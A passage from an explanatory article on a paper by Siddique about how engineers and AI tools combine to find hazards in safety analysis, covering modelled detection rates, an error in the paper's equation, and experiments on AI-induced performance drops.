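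An engineer who makes a list first and then asks the AI for gaps finds about 90 per cent. If three engineers and an AI work separately and then combine their lists, they find 88 per cent.

These numbers come from assumptions, and Siddique says that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The result depends on them. Without any shadow, the arrangement in which the AI goes first would find 95 per cent of the hazards, more than any other. The paper also mistakenly says that this arrangement would match the engineer alone if the AI found at least 74 per cent of the hazards, but its own equation gives about 84 per cent.

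The experiments it cites give the worry some support. In one, using AI lowered the performance of 758 consultants by 19 percentage points on work beyond the AI's abilities. In another, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 produced for an STPA analysis. Both tested models that are now old. More capable models may miss fewer hazards, but they could also make engineers less inclined to look for the rest. Until someone tests this with safety engineers, asking them to write their own list before they see the AI's is an easy precaution, as long as managers leave them time to do it.
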